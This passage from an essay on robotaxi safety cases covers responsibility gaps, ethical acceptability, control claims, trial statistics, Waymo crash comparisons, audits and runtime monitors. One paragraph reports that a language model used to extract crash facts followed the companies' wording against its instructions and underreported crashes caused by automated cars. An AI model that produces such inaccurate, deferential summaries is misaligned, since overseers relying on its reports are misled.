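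One missing requirement can create all three gaps. If nobody specified that robotaxis should leave a junction when too many are waiting there, it is hard to say who should have done so. Someone harmed because the robotaxis delayed an ambulance would also struggle to show which rule the company broke.

Burton and colleagues suggest a remedy for each gap. Engineers can narrow the semantic gap by restricting where the function works, though this makes it less useful. For the responsibility gap, they propose that designers adjust general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two fit, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. For the liability gap, they want the law to be neutral between technologies, so that it does not distort decisions about which to adopt. In Britain, insurers have to pay without proof of negligence only when software was driving, which is hard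 to reconcile with that aim.

### Failures that no component causes

Burton and McDermid later shifted the emphasis from gaps to complexity. They call a system complex if it behaves in ways that nobody could predict from knowledge of its parts and their interactions alone. They sort the resulting uncertainty by where it arises. People may not know what safe behaviour would be (specification uncertainty), how the technology will perform (technical uncertainty), or whether the safety argument is complete and valid (assurance uncertainty).

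Burton and McDermid also distinguish three layers at which people can act: the technology and its users, management and operations, and regulation. The San Francisco blackout shows why this is useful. They would call the stranded robotaxis a systemic failure, caused by interactions between the parts of a system or with its surroundings. A better camera would hardly have helped, but management could have parked the cars earlier, and regulators could have required a test with the whole fleet.

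This account is more practical than the three gaps because it focuses on people who can act. But it is seriously limited because Burton and McDermid consider machine learning only for specific tasks within a well-defined context. They exclude end-to-end learning, which they say needs much more research and public debate. Some cars on sale already use end-to-end learning, so their approach leaves out part of the problem where assurance is hardest.

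### Could anyone reasonably object?

Porter and colleagues extend the safety case to ethics. They call a system's use ethically acceptable if none of the groups it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Their template, PRAISE, breaks this claim down according to the four principles of justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, and respect for human autonomy. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four.

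An imaginary robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station illustrates the argument. The people making the argument list everyone affected, including passengers, residents, taxi drivers and the company's own workers. For each group, they record the expected benefits, the remaining risks and the constraints on its members' autonomy. They then look for unfair combinations, such as pedestrians bearing a risk and gaining nothing. In that case, the company has to change the service or compensate the pedestrians, and if it can do neither, it should not start the service. At the end, experts and representatives of the groups negotiate until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

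Control comes under the principle of autonomy. People near the car should be able to stop or avoid it if it malfunctions. They need enough time, knowledge and skill to do this, and controls within reach. Porter and colleagues also suggest that a robotaxi should perhaps stop safely before it hands control to a passenger or a remote worker, so that this person does not become a moral crumple zone.

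PRAISE is much better than an ordinary safety case at showing who bears risk for someone else's benefit, but its treatment of control is less developed. The published diagram does not break the claim about stopping the car into smaller claims, and its claims about autonomy do not address who may change the software later. Porter and colleagues leave responsibility to a separate argument. They also acknowledge that a powerful company could dominate the negotiation, and propose that participants imagine not knowing which group they belong to, which may be difficult for a lawyer employed by the company.

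### One claim for each power

A separate argument about control could have one claim for each of the four powers. The example below is constructed from the sources discussed here, and no standard or regulator prescribes it. Its main claim is that a fleet operator controls how its robotaxis behave at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

| Power | Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
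| Setting limits | the cars cross only in the conditions the operator has approved | tests in simulation and on roads, inside and just outside those conditions | a crossing outside them |
| Intervening | the operator can clear its cars from a junction in time | timed, unannounced drills in heavy demand | cars still waiting after the deadline |
| Revising | the operator can change the crossing rule and undo the change, and nobody can change it without its approval | records of approvals, installations and rollbacks | an unapproved change, or a car that cannot return to the old version |
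| Reviewing | an investigator can establish who or what decided on a crossing | event recorders, requests to remote assistants and their answers | a crossing that nobody can reconstruct |

The tests for setting limits have to include conditions in which the car should refuse to cross. If the operator has approved crossings only on roads with a limit of 50 km/h, a thousand successful crossings on such roads do not show that the car would refuse to cross a faster one. Simulation can cover many more combinations of traffic and weather than a test track, and road tests then check whether the simulator reproduces them accurately.

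To test intervention, the operator should order all the cars in a district to leave the junctions at the busiest hour and time how long the last one takes to move. A drill with one car and an idle assistant gives little evidence about intervention. The corresponding test for a supervising driver is a staged failure that she does not expect.

The claim about revision may well fail if the operator buys its driving software, particularly if the supplier can send an update without asking. The operator should then acknowledge in its argument that the supplier has the power to revise. That arrangement would not make the car less safe, but the operator should not promise the city that it can correct the software without the supplier.

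Review depends on what the car records. An ordinary event data recorder typically stores speed, braking and similar data for about five seconds before a crash. In the Tempe crash, the safety driver looked down six seconds before the impact and the software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it, so a five-second recording would have missed both. UN Regulation 157 requires an additional recorder for automated lane keeping. It logs when the system switches on or off, when it issues a takeover request and when it reduces or suppresses the driver's input, so an investigator can learn that the software overrode the driver. Its clock only needs to be accurate to within a second, but the log must preserve the order of events.

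These recorders can show which mode the car was in, but not whether the driver understood it. They also don't cover a remote assistant's screen, so the fleet operator has to keep the images she saw, the question she received and the answer she gave. An auditor could test these records together by staging 59 incidents and asking investigators who had not been present to work out who or what made each decision. If they were right every time, that would support a success rate above 95%.

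### What 3,000 successes prove

Suppose the fleet operator claims that its order to clear a junction fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. The calculation is the same as for drivers facing a staged failure. At a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of n independent successes in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. About 3,000 such trials are therefore needed to support the claim that the system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 cases. If one trial fails, the total required rises to about 4,740.

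For rare events, the required mileage soon becomes impractical. To support a claim of fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a rate close to the American average, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's entire fleet had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. An update that changes how the cars drive also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because different software drove those miles.

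Failures that occur together weaken the inference even more. Suppose the order works on ordinary days but fails every time during a blackout, which happens on one day in 1,000. Averaged over all days, the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the operator runs 300 trials a day for ten days, the chance that none of those days has a blackout is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, so the operator will almost certainly record 3,000 successes. If the failures were independent, the chance of 3,000 successes would be 5%. To get equally strong evidence, the operator would need trials on about 3,000 different days, which takes more than eight years. Cutting the power on purpose, on a test track or in simulation, would be much quicker, though an error in the simulator can affect every simulated run.

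The same problem affects a human backup. Suppose the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and the driver misses one in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss only one hazard in 100,000. But if low sun causes a tenth of the software's misses and also blinds the driver each time, both miss about one in 9,000, roughly 11 times as many. Anyone who multiplies the two rates has to show that the same conditions do not cause both to fail.

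### What crash rates show

Waymo's comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers is the largest of its kind, covering 271.3 million miles in five American areas up to the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its cars' crashes, taken from federally required reports, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, mostly on the kinds of road its cars use. It adjusts the human crash rates to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

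| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. Chance matters with so few crashes, but even an underlying figure of 9 would be about 85% below the benchmark.

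This is the company's own analysis, and it depends on some debatable choices. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Some robotaxis also crash while empty, when there are no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among more severe crashes, 44% of those with people on board caused an injury, compared with 28% overall. Scaling Waymo's injury rate up by that ratio, a rough adjustment across different data, would leave it 72% below the human rate. Removing the correction for unreported crashes as well would leave it about 59% below.

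Outside researchers have also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. To make the figures comparable, its researchers counted only the 22% of company-reported crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS and Waymo figures cover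 different crashes over different periods, so they do not contradict each other, but a city deciding on a permit should probably look at both.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. These results weaken an objection from critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), who say that comparing Waymo with the human average mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works, because the average includes old cars and distracted drivers.

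The pattern of crashes is also encouraging. Jang compared types of crash, which requires no mileage data, so the comparison could include companies that do not publish their mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it. For human drivers, the two are equally common. If the automated cars cause some of these collisions by braking abruptly, the ratio makes them look safer than they are. Waymo's advantage is also among its smallest in rear-end crashes, at 48% for injuries.

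These findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars, on the streets where they have driven, injure fewer people than human drivers would. They do not apply to other companies' cars or to driver assistance. They also provide very little evidence about who controls the cars' decisions, because the crash rate is the same whether a remote assistant or the software alone prevents a crash. The crash rate also leaves out cases where a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman told reporters that overall safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down such incidents.

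The federal reports do not consistently record who was driving. Waymo entered "None" as the driver of its driverless cars, while Cruise entered a remote driver. Jang found that a search for crashes without a driver from 2021 to 2024 returned 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. A remote person may have been steering in some of the crashes this search left out, but the form does not show whether one was. Adding a field for who was steering and braking, and another for any remote advice in the minute before the crash, would be a simple improvement.

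### Auditors and monitors

A company that writes its own argument and chooses its own evidence has an incentive to be lenient, so someone else should check both. ISO 26262 requires independent reviews. For the most dangerous functions, the reviewers must be independent of the developers in management, resources and authority to release the product, but they may work for the same company. Fisher and colleagues reserve "certification" for a decision by an independent body.

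Outside testers can find problems that developers have missed. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations. These results can't be used to judge commercial robotaxis, whose makers do not publish their software for anyone to test.

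Audits have limits even when access is good. An auditor who inspects 299 random trips and finds no fault can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of trips have one. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week, so a clean audit would be consistent with up to 5,000 faulty trips each week. A software update the following night could also make the result obsolete. Auditors therefore need to examine how the company approves changes as well as how the current version drives.

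Runtime monitoring covers the time between audits. A separate program watches the driving software and slows or stops the car if the software exceeds its limits. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) describes a move towards such checks during operation, because engineers cannot foresee every danger at design time. The paper still regards simulation and testing as the only realistic way to validate a whole system.

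A monitor has to be extremely reliable to be useful. One that checks the car ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, each car will stop or ask for help without reason about once every 28 hours of driving. With 4,000 cars on the road, the remote assistants will get 144 false alarms an hour. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers.

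A monitor that relies on the same camera as the driving software may fail when the software does. It also cannot recognise a danger that its designers never imagined. Burton and McDermid argue that this kind of ignorance can only be resolved from outside the system. A monitor that checks control of the car would be easier to build than one that checks its driving, because delays are simple to measure. It could park some cars when the wait for an assistant becomes too long. Somebody would still have to set the time limit and decide who may switch the monitor off.

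### Does the person who signs understand?

In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that the person who accepts a safety case may understand less and less of what they are accepting. Software, including a tool Bloomfield has worked on, can now assemble parts of a safety case, which can save time and remove errors. But the document may be coherent and complete even if nobody involved understands its assumptions. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step.

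Jang's crash study showed this danger by accident. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to extract facts from the companies' accounts of their crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. Its answers tended to follow the companies' own wording, although Jang had instructed it to go by the points of contact. Jang noticed because the reports also contained separate data fields, which the study used for the rear-end result. A manager who had read only the model's summary would probably have believed it.

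Bloomfield proposes two additional documents. An "Understanding Basis" would justify why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision, and what could overturn it. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", each person involved would explain what she understands, which doubts remain and how she has dealt with them. Reviewers could also be given a convincing but faulty argument to see whether they notice the fault, or have to defend the real argument without the tool's help.

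The tracing condition of meaningful human control requires a person who understands the system, and these proposals would make that easier to check. Bloomfield calls the work preliminary and reports no trials, so nobody knows whether the documents improve decisions. They could become routine paperwork, and a language model could write a fluent statement of personal understanding in seconds. The tests seem more promising than the documents because they are harder to fake. Before a manager approves robotaxis for dark junctions, an auditor could take away her documents and ask how many cars can wait at once before she would suspend the service, and who would carry out that order at two in the morning.
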